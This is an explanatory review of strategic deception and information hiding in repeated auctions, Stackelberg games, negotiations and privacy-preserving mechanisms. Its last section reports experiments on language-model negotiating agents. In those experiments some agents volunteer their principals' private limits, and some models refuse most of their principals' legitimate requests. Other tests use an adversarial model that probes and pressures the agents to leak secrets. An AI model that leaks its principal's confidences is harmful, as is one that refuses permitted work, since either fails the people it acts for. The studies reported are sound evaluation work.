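When the buyer's value varies from round to round, Amin and colleagues recommend alternating between testing prices and selling at the price that tested best. The testing has to last longer than accurate estimates require, so that a buyer who lies during it gives up more good purchases. This works only if the buyer is much less patient than the seller. Amin and colleagues think such impatience is common in advertising, where an impression soon after someone has looked at a product can be worth far more than a later one.

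### How a bidder can mislead a learning auctioneer

*Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (Calauzènes, Perchet and colleagues, 2019) derives how a patient bidder should respond to a seller that first tests and then exploits. The seller runs auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, and it uses the bids from the first stage to set a minimum price for the second stage. The bidder has to use the same bidding rule in both stages, since real sellers keep updating their estimates.

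Take a bidder whose value for each slot is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with one rival whose bids are spread in the same way. If the bidder is honest, the seller sets a minimum price of 0.5. The bidder could instead bid honestly only when its value $v$ is above 0.7, and otherwise bid

$$\frac{0.21}{1 - v}$$

It then bids too much for slots it hardly wants (0.23 when its value is 0.1) and too little for those it values moderately (0.525 when its value is 0.6).

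The chance that the bidder's bid exceeds a minimum price $r$ between 0.21 and 0.7 is now $0.21/r$. The seller multiplies this chance by $r$ to estimate its revenue from the bidder, and gets 0.21 for every such price. Calauzènes and colleagues assume that a seller picks the lowest of several equally good prices, so the minimum price falls from 0.5 to 0.21.

In this example, distorting its first-stage bids raises the bidder's average gain in the second stage from 0.083 to 0.142 per auction. The distortion costs it only about 0.003 per auction in the first stage, so it is worthwhile unless testing takes up more than about 95% of all auctions. Calauzènes and colleagues proved that such a threshold exists whenever the rivals are the same in both stages and the first stage has no minimum price. A seller can make honest bidding the better choice for the bidder by testing for longer, but it then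 has fewer auctions left to use the results in.

### Followers who imitate another type

Sales are one example of a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. If the leader's strategy is random, the follower sees the probabilities but not the outcome. The leader's Stackelberg value is the most it can get when the follower responds optimally. If several responses are equally good for the follower, the usual convention is that it picks the one the leader prefers.

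Suppose a shop decides how often to charge for a service rather than give it away, and a customer must decide whether to order before knowing if it will be free. The shop earns 1 if it charges and 0 if it doesn't. The customer gains 0 from an order the shop charges for, 1 from a free one, and 0.2 from going elsewhere. The shop's best commitment is to charge 80% of the time, which gives the customer an expected 0.2 whether they order or go elsewhere, and gives the shop its Stackelberg value of 0.8.

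A shop that doesn't know how much the customer gains from going elsewhere can try to find out. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) and Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) designed algorithms that find the best commitment by trying different strategies and observing the follower's responses. In this example, bisection would be enough. The customer orders when the shop charges 50% of the time and again at 75%, but leaves at 87.5%, and the shop soon closes in on 80%.

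These algorithms assume that the follower is myopic, meaning it chooses the best response in each round without considering later rounds. A customer who plans ahead could act as if going elsewhere were worth 0.99 and leave whenever the shop charges more than 1% of the time. The shop would settle on charging 1% of the time, which gives the customer 0.99 per order and the shop 0.01.

This adapts an example from *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), which works out how far such deception can go. The follower can pretend that its favourite response to every strategy but one is whatever hurts the leader most. The leader will then choose the remaining strategy if it offers at least what the leader could guarantee itself against a hostile follower. The follower can therefore bring about any outcome that meets this minimum, using consistent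 false preferences that a computer can find quickly. The minimum doesn't protect the shop, because a hostile customer could always leave it with nothing.

A leader that expects deception can sometimes remove the reason for it. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who attacks one. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the poacher knows which.

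| Patrolled, attacked | Ranger | Poacher A | Poacher B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1, area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1, area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2, area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2, area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a known type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then expects 0 from either area and, by the usual convention, attacks area 1, which gives the ranger 0.5. Against a known type B, the ranger should patrol each area half the time and gets 0. If the ranger tries to learn the type from the poacher's behaviour, type A can imitate type B so that the ranger patrols area 1 only half the time. Type A then attacks area 1 and gets 1 on average instead of 0, while the ranger gets 0 against both types.

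The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 slightly more than half the time against type B, so that type B prefers to attack area 2. This lowers the ranger's payoff against type B by about 0.005. A type A poacher posing as type B would now have to attack area 2 as well, for an average payoff of −1/3, so it stops pretending. The ranger's average payoff rises from 0 to almost 0.25.

Finding such a policy can be much harder than finding a good lie. Gan and colleagues proved that no fast method can even approximate the leader's best policy in every case, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The problem becomes manageable if the leader may pick at random among several strategies for each type of follower and requires that no type gains by lying.

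The follower's deception can also help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. A leader who knows the follower has these payoffs commits to defecting, and each gets −2. If the follower consistently acts as if it prefers mutual cooperation, the leader can safely commit to cooperating, and each gets −1.

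### When both sides choose their algorithms

An algorithm can look successful only because its opponent is naive. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the choice of algorithm as a game. Chance picks a game, and two players play it for many rounds. Before the first round, each player chooses an algorithm that will select its moves based on the player's information and everything the player has observed so far. A pair of algorithms is in equilibrium if neither player could raise its long-run average payoff by switching to another one. The results cover games with any mixture of common and opposed interests, whereas the Aumann–Maschler theorem covers only zero-sum games.

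The game is drawn at random, and one player knows which game it is. The other receives a signal that reveals the game with some probability below 1 and is otherwise a random draw. Each player's benchmark is its Stackelberg value, which is what it could get as leader with full information, averaged over the possible games.

The informed player can always reach this benchmark in some equilibrium. It plays its best commitment for the actual game in every round, and its opponent uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. This ensures that, in hindsight, the opponent couldn't have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another. The opponent therefore moves towards the best response without needing to know the game. The opponent can't improve on that, and earlier work had shown that the informed player can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against such an opponent.

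Weaker learning algorithms don't give their users the same protection. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues showing that when a buyer uses a common low-regret algorithm such as EXP3, a seller who understands the algorithm can take almost everything the purchases are worth to the buyer. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) is about finding bidding algorithms that keep regret low and also resist exploitation by a strategic auctioneer.

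The less informed player has no such guarantee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues constructed two equally likely games in which this player falls short of its benchmark in every equilibrium. The table shows the version where the less informed player has no signal, with the informed player's payoff listed first. The informed player chooses A or B, and the uninformed player chooses C or D.

| | Game 1, C | Game 1, D | Game 2, C | Game 2, D |
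|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 1 | 16, −32 | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| B | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

In game 1, the informed player prefers A whatever the uninformed player does, so the best the uninformed player can do is play C and get 1. In game 2, if the uninformed player knew the game, it could commit to D. The informed player would respond with B, since 0.1 is better than 0, and the uninformed player would get 2. The uninformed player's benchmark is therefore 1.5, the average of 1 and 2.

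To reach it, the uninformed player has to find out which game it is in. Its own payoffs are the same in both games, so it has to rely on the informed player's behaviour. But in game 2, the informed player gets about 1 when its opponent plays C and almost nothing when its opponent plays D, so it can secure the better outcome by playing A as it would in game 1. The uninformed player then can't risk playing D, which would make it lose 32, and gets 1 in both games.

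The proof rules out cleverer arrangements as well. Suppose some equilibrium did give the uninformed player 1.5 on average.

1. In game 1, the players can end up at B and D in at most an eighth of the rounds. Otherwise the informed player would do better by always playing A.
2. Also in game 1, they can end up at A and D in at most an eighth of the rounds. Otherwise the uninformed player would lose so much that it would do better by always playing C.
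3. To average 1.5 over both games, the uninformed player must then get its payoff of 2 in at least seven eighths of the rounds in game 2. This leaves the informed player with at most about 0.21 per round there.
4. If the informed player behaves in game 2 exactly as it would in game 1, its opponent plays D in at most a quarter of the rounds. The informed player then gets at least 0.675 per round, so it would switch, and the supposed equilibrium isn't one.

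A signal about the game doesn't necessarily remove the problem, even if it is nearly always right. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues can construct a similar pair of games for any accuracy below 100%, but the payoffs have to become more extreme as the signal improves. If the signal reveals the game 90% of the time, the 16 becomes 304 and the −32 becomes −608. The result therefore shows that a small gap in knowledge can matter indefinitely, but not that it usually does.

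### Knowing the game without profiting from it

The uninformed player may fail to reach its benchmark even if it learns which game it is in. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show this by adding near-copies of A and C to both games. In one equilibrium, the informed player uses A in game 1 and the near-copy of A in game 2, because each gives it a slightly higher payoff in that game. The uninformed player's best response also differs between the games, so it can eventually tell them apart. But if it used this knowledge to insist on the outcome it prefers in game 2, the informed player would go back to behaving the same way in both games.

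Information from elsewhere doesn't have this drawback. If the uninformed player receives outside signals that become more and more accurate, until it is practically certain of the game, there is an equilibrium in which it reaches its benchmark. This is because the informed player can't stop the signals by changing its own behaviour. A supplier's published accounts or past contracts could provide such signals to a buyer's agent, but the supplier's reactions to the agent's offers could not. If the signals remain even slightly unreliable, however, the same kind of counterexample applies.

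When neither player starts out fully informed, the one with the better signal can lose its advantage. In one example, one action gives the less informed player between 1 and 2 in the first game and between 3 and 7 in the second, so it can identify the game by trying that action once. Its opponent's payoffs are the same in both games, so the opponent learns nothing from them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that for any two imperfect signals, there are games in which the better-informed player can't reach its benchmark and others in which the less informed player can't.

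### When a leader can profit from learning

The benchmark in *Is Knowledge Power?* is demanding because it assumes a player who knew the game from the start. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) use a less demanding benchmark in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, comparing a leader that adapts to what it observes with one that repeats the best fixed strategy. Their leader commits in advance to a policy for all rounds, including how it will respond to the follower's actions, and both sides care equally about the future.

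A seller facing one buyer with a fixed value cannot meet even this lower standard. No policy that adjusts prices to the buyer's past choices earns more on average than charging the best one-time price in every round. Albert and colleagues call this the No Learning Theorem, though the result was already well known in research on pricing.

The proof turns the series of sales into a single sale. The seller asks the buyer for its value, works out what a buyer with that value would do in every round, and carries out one round picked at random. The buyer has no reason to lie, because telling the truth gets it the average result of its own best plan. The single sale earns as much as the series does per round, so the series can't earn more per round than the best single sale.

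In the two-period example with equally likely values of 10 and 6, the seller could charge 8 first, then 8 again after a purchase or 6 after a refusal. This corresponds to a single sale in which the buyer can get the good for certain at 8 or have a 50% chance of getting it at 6. A buyer with a value of 10 expects to gain 2 from either option, so it is willing to choose the first. The seller earns 8 from high-value buyers and an average of 3 from low-value ones, or 5.5 overall, which is less than the 6 it gets from always charging 6.

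The theorem can fail when the seller isn't free to choose its prices. In one of Albert and colleagues' examples, the buyer's value is 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. The best price is 96, which earns 32 per round. If the seller can only use prices of 22, 40 and 61, or random mixtures of them, the best fixed policy has an average price of 35 and earns 23.3 per round. The seller can do better over two rounds by charging 61 first and dropping the average price to 35 only if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a value of 96 would rather buy twice at 61 than wait, so the seller earns 26.2 per round, which is still less than 32.

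A leader can gain much more from learning in other settings than in pricing. For example, a ranger might earn 1 for patrolling the area a poacher attacks and 0 otherwise. One type of poacher values only the left area, and the other values only the right. A poacher gains 1 from attacking the area it values if the ranger is elsewhere, 0.5 if the ranger is there, and nothing from attacking the other area. If the two types are equally likely, any fixed patrol earns the ranger an expected 0.5 per round. Asking the poacher doesn't help, because either type would name the area it doesn't value.

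The ranger can instead patrol the left area until the poacher attacks the right, and patrol the right from then on. A poacher who wants the right area could hide this only by attacking the left, which is worth nothing to it. It therefore attacks the right immediately, even though this reveals its preference. Over ten rounds, the ranger earns 9.5 on average instead of 5. Unlike giving a false answer, acting against its preference would lower the poacher's payoff in every round it did so.

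Albert and colleagues turned this into a general condition. Suppose the leader plays its best fixed strategy, and some group of follower types responds with actions that no other type would choose. Suppose also that the leader would prefer a different strategy against this group alone. If there are enough rounds, the leader can then gain by playing the fixed strategy until the last round and switching only if the follower has acted like a member of the group in every earlier round. Followers could mislead the leader only by choosing worse actions in all the earlier rounds, and they would lose more from this than they could gain in the last round.

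Pricing never meets this condition. At the best one-time price, some type of buyer is always indifferent between buying and refusing, so that buyer can imitate either response without losing anything immediately.

Games with random payoffs often meet the condition. Albert and colleagues generated 100 games for each of several sizes. With five actions for each side, 40 of the 100 games met the condition when there were two follower types, and 71 did when there were five. With 15 follower actions, these numbers rose to 73 and 98. Learning can also be worthwhile in games that don't meet the condition, so the proportions of games in which it is worthwhile may be higher.

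These figures are weak evidence about bargaining, where payoffs aren't random. Haggling over one price is close to the case the theorem covers. A negotiation over several issues might be more like the ranger's problem, since an opponent who wants to hide that it cares most about delivery may have to keep accepting late deliveries. Even then, the learner must be able to promise to wait before using what it learns. Without that promise, the opponent faces the ratchet effect again and has more reason to hide its priorities from the start.

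## Methods that limit what is disclosed, and what they cost

An opponent often can't commit to ignoring what it learns, so an agent may prefer to limit what it reveals. Decoy queries hide what the agent is looking for from someone who sees its questions, but they don't hide what can be inferred from its offers and actions. The agent has to act differently than it otherwise would to disguise those, and it loses deals or reward as a result. It can also send its preferences through a procedure that releases only what an agreement requires.

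### Adding noise to offers

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, considers an agent that negotiates, for example, an insurance premium with a secret upper limit $\theta$. Without protection, its offer in round $t$ of $T$ is

$$o_t = o_1 + (\theta - o_1)\left(\tfrac{t}{T}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $o_1$ is a starting point and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the agent concedes. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, there are five rounds, and the agent offers 2,200 and then 2,400. An insurer who knows the formula can tell that the offers will rise by 200 per round and reach the limit, 3,000, in round five. Encrypting the limit wouldn't help, because the insurer never needs to see it.

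Rani's method adds a random amount to each offer, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_t = \sigma_{\max}\left(1 - \tfrac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta}$$

The noise is largest in the early rounds and shrinks as the deadline approaches, at a rate that depends on $\beta$. If the resulting offer is above $\theta$, the agent offers $\theta$ instead.

The aim is differential privacy, a standard first developed for databases, where it means that one person's record hardly affects what the database releases. Here it means that two similar limits should produce similar offers. For any limits $\theta$ and $\theta'$ that differ by at most $\Delta$, and any set $S$ of possible offer sequences, the noisy sequence $M$ must satisfy

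$$\Pr[M(\theta) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(\theta') \in S] + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible, any set of sequences of offers is at most about 11% more likely under one limit than under the other, so the offers are weak evidence of which limit is true.

Rani tested the method on 3,000 simulated three-round negotiations, with limits between 0 and 1 and $\sigma_{\max} = 0.25$. Three kinds of program tried to guess the limit to within 0.05. Always guessing the middle of the range would succeed about 10% of the time.

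| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees guess the limit | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Random forest guesses the limit | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Neural network guesses the limit | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Negotiations that end in agreement | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Agreed price as a share of the limit | 0.890 | 0.908 |

The last row is a loss for a buyer, though Rani counts it as a small improvement. The buyer pays 90.8% of its limit instead of 89.0%, so it keeps 9.2% instead of 11.0%, about a sixth less. With $\sigma_{\max} = 1$, the programs' average accuracy falls to 26.5%, but the buyer keeps less than 5% of its limit.

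The protection is also weaker than it appears in the table. The programs were trained on negotiations without noise, so the noisy offers were unlike their training data. Rani also tried a neural network that adapted to the noise, and its accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.1%. But the random forest reached 40.2% without adapting, so the adaptive network was a weak test of the protection.

The formulas suggest a much simpler attack, in which the insurer takes the agent's third offer to be its limit, $\theta$. The third round is the last, and the planned offer in that round is $\theta$. The noise should have shrunk to zero by then, but Rani keeps its standard deviation at 0.05 or more. Half the time the noise is positive, and the agent cuts the offer back to exactly $\theta$. When the noise is negative, the offer is still within 0.05 of $\theta$ about 68% of the time. In negotiations that reach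 the third round, the insurer's guess would therefore be within 0.05 of $\theta$ about 84% of the time.

Rani acknowledges that cutting offers back to the secret limit can reveal it, and recommends cutting them back to a public ceiling above the limit instead. The agent might then offer more than its principal can pay. The privacy proof covers only the version with the public ceiling, which Rani didn't test.

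Even there, the guarantee is loose. Rani adds up a privacy loss of $\Delta/\sigma_t$ for each round. With the experiment's settings, including $\Delta = 1$, the total $\varepsilon$ is at least 4 + 4 + 20 = 28, which would allow a sequence to be a trillion times more likely under one limit than under another. For limits only 0.05 apart, the total is at least 1.4, which would allow a factor of about four. Rani notes that the total may be large and relies on the measured accuracy instead. That accuracy was measured only on simulated agents that follow the concession formula, so it may not carry over to real negotiations.

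Noise also protects the agent less when it deals with the same opponent repeatedly. If the agent negotiates the same contract 100 times with fresh noise each time, an insurer can reduce the noise by a factor of ten by averaging the offers. As in the earlier guessing game, the protection lasts longer if the agent makes its random choice once and keeps to it.

### Acting so that an observer infers the wrong rewards

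Preferences can also concern many places or situations at once. Forest rangers, for example, want to patrol where the animals are without revealing those places to poachers. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studies an agent with a secret reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The observer uses inverse reinforcement learning to search for the reward function that best explains the agent's behaviour.

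An older method makes the agent act as randomly as possible while keeping its expected reward above a chosen floor, $E_{\min}$. Suppose three areas are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the rangers. The most random patrol with a given average reward visits an area worth $r$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where a lower floor means a smaller $\lambda$. The rangers visit the three areas 9%, 24% and 67% of the time when $\lambda = 1$, and 30%, 33% and 37% of the time when $\lambda = 0.1$.

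The extra randomness brings the frequencies closer together but leaves their order unchanged. Chirra and colleagues proved that an observer who knows the frequencies exactly can recover a reward function that correctly ranks every possible way of acting, unless the agent acts completely at random. In some experiments, ten recorded runs were enough for an observer to find behaviour that earned almost the maximum true reward.

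Their alternative, called Max Misinformation, has the agent seek out actions that its best policy would avoid:

1. Find the best policy $\pi^*$ for the true rewards, with enough randomness that it takes every action sometimes.
2. Give each action an "anti-reward", $r^-$, that is high where the best policy rarely goes. One version is $-\log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, for action $a$ in situation $s$.
3. Choose the policy that solves

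$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^-] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \ge E_{\min}$$

In the patrol example, a nearly optimal policy might visit the three areas 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7% of the time, which makes the anti-rewards 4.1, 2.1 and 0.1. With a floor of 2, the rangers could divide their time equally between areas 1 and 3. A poacher would then think these two areas are equally valuable and area 2 is the worst, but the rangers' average reward would fall from 3 to 2. With a floor of 2.5, they could divide their time between areas 2 and 3, which hides which of those is better but shows that area 1 is worth least.

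The agent's average loss is at most the difference between the best possible reward and the floor, and the user chooses this limit in advance. Methods that add noise to the agent's learning process don't guarantee such a limit.

*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024), the extended version of the paper, measures the correlation between the rewards an observer recovers and the true ones. The table gives this correlation for an observer who knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Zero means the observer recovered nothing useful, and 1 means a perfect match. Each range covers three versions of the anti-reward, or two in the last row.

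| Test | Most random behaviour | Max Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated problems | 0.98 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| Icy grid with holes, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Icy grid with holes, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Four connected rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Four connected rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Switching between network set-ups for security | 0.09 | 0.22 to 0.46 |

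The extended version states that Max Misinformation did better in every environment, but the last row contradicts this. The version of the anti-reward shown above did slightly better than a leading noise-based method in all three environments tested (for example, 0.05 against 0.11 on the icy grid), but a version based on how often the agent visits each situation did worse in all three.

Chirra and colleagues also tested observers who knew that the agent was misleading them. These observers sorted the agent's visits into clusters and assumed that one cluster, either the most visited or a random one, showed the true preferences. They did worse than observers who took the behaviour at face value. However, neither kind fully used knowledge of the agent's method. A better-informed observer could run that method, Max Misinformation, on many candidate reward functions and keep those that reproduce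 the agent's behaviour.

An agent can be unsafe even when the correlation is low. A poacher who can predict where the rangers will be tomorrow may not care what they value, and Max Misinformation makes prediction easier because its policies are deterministic. The extended version suggests computing several misleading policies and picking one at random for each run. If each policy meets the reward floor, the mixture does too.

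### Exchanging only what an agreement needs

Two agents that want to coordinate may be able to find an acceptable plan without revealing all their preferences. Probine, Kulkarni and Topcu (2025), in *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives*, give the example of a drone and a truck that share a delivery. The drone can't cross dense trees and the truck struggles on poor roads, so they have to hand the package over. Each has private preferences about where it ends up. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither can improve on alone:

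1. Pick a possible final location.
2. Ask each player for the positions from which it could not force an outcome it strictly prefers to that location.
3. Look for a route to the location that stays within both players' lists. If there is one, neither player gains by leaving it, because the other can then prevent anything better. The players exchange the plans for doing so, and the search is over.
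4. If there is no such route, try another location.

Probine and colleagues proved that if nobody stops early, this procedure either finds an equilibrium or shows that none exists. The proof assumes strategies that eventually end the game.

To protect a secret, such as whether it prefers location $a$ to location $c$, a player checks each answer before giving it. It gives the answer only if it can find two sets of preferences, one in which the secret is true and one in which it is false, that would both have produced all its answers so far, including the new one. Otherwise, it stops.

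Stopping could reveal the secret if only players with one kind of preference ever had to stop. Before every question, each player therefore prepares two dummy sets of preferences, one for each possible secret. It also stops whenever it would have to stop if either set were real, so that a stop is consistent with both possibilities.

In one delivery example with five possible outcomes, three questions were enough to find an equilibrium ending at location $d$ without revealing whether the first player prefers $a$ to $c$. But the method guarantees only that both answers remain possible, not that they are equally likely. An opponent could still be 99% sure of the answer, which may be all it needs. The less demanding guarantee for hiding a fixed target has the same weakness.

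The alternatives may also depend on the player being unable to compare some outcomes, which the model allows. Suppose the answers show that a player prefers $a$ to $b$ but doesn't prefer $c$ to $b$. If the player can rank every outcome, it must prefer $a$ to $c$. That preference stays secret only if the opponent thinks the player might have no view about how $c$ compares with the others.

The protocol protects only the information a player has chosen to keep secret. In the last step, each player reveals exactly which outcomes it prefers to the agreed one. The protocol also assumes that players answer truthfully, without showing that they would do so when they could gain by lying.

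Stopping leaves the players without an equilibrium, so they lose whatever they would have gained by coordinating. Probine and colleagues used 1,000 random sets of preferences over the nine locations of a small grid to measure how soon this happens. They asked about the locations in random order, but left the two involved in the secret until last. The player had stopped by the third question in 23% of cases and by the sixth in 36%.

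A more permissive check, which accepts any alternative preferences that would produce the same lists, never stopped at the first question. But it had stopped by the sixth in 60% of cases, because the program searched only a limited number of alternatives. The experiment doesn't show how often the players would have found an equilibrium before stopping.

### Telling the truth to a mediator

Both sides can also give their preferences to a third party that works out the result. In a sealed second-price auction, for example, Cara does best by bidding 60, which is what the painting is worth to her, because the price she pays depends only on Dev's bid. If she bid 50 and Dev bid 55, she would miss a painting she could have bought for 55. If she bid 70 and Dev bid 65, she would pay 65 for something worth 60 to her.

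The revelation principle extends this idea to other games. Players can reach any equilibrium result of a game by instead reporting their types truthfully to a mediator, who plays for each of them the strategy that the reported type would have used in that equilibrium. A player who lies gets the result of acting like another type in the original game, which they had no reason to do.

This argument requires the mediator to use the reports only for that purpose. In the earlier sale, where the buyer's value was equally likely to be 10 or 6, the seller charged everyone 6. A mediator could ask for the buyer's value and announce a price of 6 whatever the answer, so a buyer with a value of 10 would lose nothing by admitting it. If the seller asks and can still set the price, it will charge 10 after hearing "10", so the buyer won't say it. The ratchet effect is the same problem in a series of sales.

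Ausubel and Milgrom note that Vickrey's design, which includes the second-price auction, is rarely used in practice despite economists' enthusiasm for it. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, attribute this partly to fear of cheating and especially to bidders' reluctance to reveal their true values. Gao and Tang (2025), in *Private From Whom?*, quote the 1990 paper's example of firms that bid for oil leases. The winner must then negotiate with drilling contractors, who can tell from its bid how much it can afford to give up.

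Suppose a lease is worth $v = 60$ to a firm, and the best rival bid $m$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. After the auction, contractors take a share $s$ of the difference between the firm's bid $b$ and the price it paid. The firm's expected gain is

$$\frac{1}{100}\int_0^b \left[v - m - s(b-m)\right]dm = \frac{1}{100}\left(vb - \frac{(1+s)b^2}{2}\right)$$

which is largest at $b = v/(1+s)$. If the contractors take a third, the firm should bid 45. It then loses the lease whenever the best rival bid is between 45 and 60, even if the rival values it less. If the contractors know that the firm is understating its value and correct for this, it does best to go down to 30.

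Sometimes the auctioneer itself uses the bids later. Haupt and Hitzig (2021), in *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, cite a lawsuit in which Texas and other states alleged that Google used advertisers' past bids in second-price auctions to set personalised minimum prices for them.

### Keeping bids from the auctioneer

Cryptography can prevent an auctioneer from reading bids, so bidders don't have to trust the auctioneer not to misuse them. *Privacy Preserving Auctions and Mechanism Design* (Naor, Pinkas and Sumner, 1999) divides the work between two parties. One prepares an encrypted program that computes the result, and the auctioneer runs it on encrypted bids. Unless the two collude, neither learns more about the bids than the result shows.

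Bidders still have to believe the system works. Haupt and Hitzig mention a survey in which only 61% of WhatsApp users believed the company's claim that their messages were end-to-end encrypted. The extra computation can also be a problem in advertising auctions, which run in a fraction of a second.

Haupt and Hitzig ask how much privacy is possible with yes-or-no questions put to one person at a time. They call a procedure contextually private if it distinguishes between two possible types of a person only when the difference would change the outcome, given everyone else's types. A descending auction meets this standard. The price falls until someone accepts it, so the auctioneer learns only that the losers hadn't accepted yet.

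Some procedures, including the second-price auction, can't avoid collecting information that turns out not to affect the outcome. A simpler case is two colleagues who will swap shifts only if both want to. If their manager asks one first and she says yes, but the other then says no, the manager has learned that she wanted to swap even though her answer made no difference. Asking in the other order creates the same risk for her colleague. According to Haupt and Hitzig, the problem arises when people can change the outcome together but not individually. If neither colleague wants to swap, for example, the shifts would change only if both answers did.

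The manager could avoid this by asking both people "Do you both want to swap?" and having a ballot box or a computer report only the combined answer. Haupt and Hitzig show that the second-price auction also becomes contextually private when the auctioneer can ask how many bidders would pay a certain price without learning which ones. This requires a trustworthy way to count the answers.

Keeping information from the auctioneer can also reveal more to the other bidders. In a sealed first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, the auctioneer sees every bid, but losers learn only that someone outbid them. In a descending auction, the auctioneer doesn't see the losing bids, but the losers learn the winning bid from the price at which the auction stops. Gao and Tang proved that such a trade-off is unavoidable for a broad class of outcome rules, as long as the auctioneer communicates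 separately with each bidder and uses neither random choices nor cryptography. They assume an auctioneer can't credibly promise to forget an answer.

Some auctions still reveal more than they need to. If Cara values the painting at 60 and Dev at 20, the auctioneer learns both numbers in a sealed second-price auction. In an ascending auction, Dev drops out at 20 and Cara pays 20, so the auctioneer learns only that Cara's value is at least 20. The bidders learn the same in both cases. Gao and Tang suggest that privacy from other bidders may matter more in a single procurement auction, and privacy from the auctioneer in repeated ones, where past bids can influence future minimum prices.

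### What the outcome gives away

Even perfect cryptography can't hide what the outcome implies. Cara has to know she owes 20, and from this she can tell what the painting is worth to Dev. Similarly, suppose a mediator secretly receives honest reservation prices from a buyer and a seller and sets the price halfway between them. A buyer who reported 60 and pays 50 knows the seller would have accepted 40.

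The only way to reveal less is to make the outcome depend less on what people want. If the mediator instead fixes the price at 50 in advance, a deal shows the buyer only that the seller would accept 50 or less. But a buyer willing to pay 48 then can't trade with a seller who would accept 40. If the two reservation prices are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 100, the average total gain is 12.5 with the fixed price, compared with 16.7 if every worthwhile trade took place. The fixed price therefore gives up a quarter of the possible gains in exchange for the added privacy.

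## Language-model agents that bargain for people

An agent that makes only numerical offers reveals its limit if its opponent can infer it from those offers. Agents built on language models negotiate in ordinary sentences, so they can also reveal their limit by stating it. Several recent experiments measured how often they do this and whether the other side profits from it.

### What agents tell the other side

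*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models in 1,435 simulated negotiations each, over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each agent acted for a simulated principal and could ask for the principal's approval before agreeing to anything. It knew various private facts and the worst terms the principal would accept. Liu counted this limit as disclosed when the agent wrote the exact figure in a sentence that presented it as a limit.

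The models disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, with a median of 33%. All but one disclosed the limit more often than they accepted terms worse than it, so obeying a limit and keeping it secret are separate skills. A counterparty that probed for secrets learned the limit only about one percentage point more often than a cooperative one, which suggests that the agents mostly volunteered it. In one negotiation, an internet provider offered a customer's agent a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, and the provider gave her $145.

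*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests agents against another language model that probes for information and applies pressure. In one example, an agent is selling a car for an owner who would take $12,000 and doesn't want the buyer to know. The agent can weaken her position by leaking the figure, or just by saying that she seems "pretty motivated". In other tests, the principal asks for help with something harmless, such as summarising her own notes, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

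Nine of the 13 models were fairly selective about what they refused. Three others, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-27B, kept secrets well but refused most of their own principals' legitimate requests. The table shows how often each kind of failure occurred. Li and Shi wrote the later tests after finishing their methods.

| | Leaked a withheld fact | Leaked a private limit | Refused a legitimate request |
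|---|---|---|---|
| Selective models, original tests | 12% | 2% | 14% |
| Selective models, later tests | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| Over-refusing models, original tests | 3% | 0% | 67% |
| Over-refusing models, later tests | 1% | 0% | 82% |

The selective models may have leaked less in the original tests because those tests came from a collection with many harmless requests. Leak rates therefore depend heavily on how often an agent faces someone trying to extract a secret.

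Li and Shi tried several remedies, including a prompt that tells the agent to treat the counterparty as an unverifiable stranger and a method for training smaller models to imitate a well-behaved one. None produced an agent that rarely leaked and rarely over-refused. They conclude that the trade-off between leaking and over-refusing is structural. Li works at a company that sells agents for billing disputes. When Liu tried Li and Shi's prompt on Qwen3.5-9B, it reduced breaches of the principal's instructions and confidences, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

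The task doesn't seem to force agents to choose between keeping secrets and getting the right result. Liu also wrote a simple rule-based agent that never disclosed anything it shouldn't and still handled 92% of the negotiations correctly, compared with 75% for the best language model. Liu knew how the scenarios were constructed when writing the rules, so this isn't a fair contest, but it shows that an agent can do both in these negotiations.

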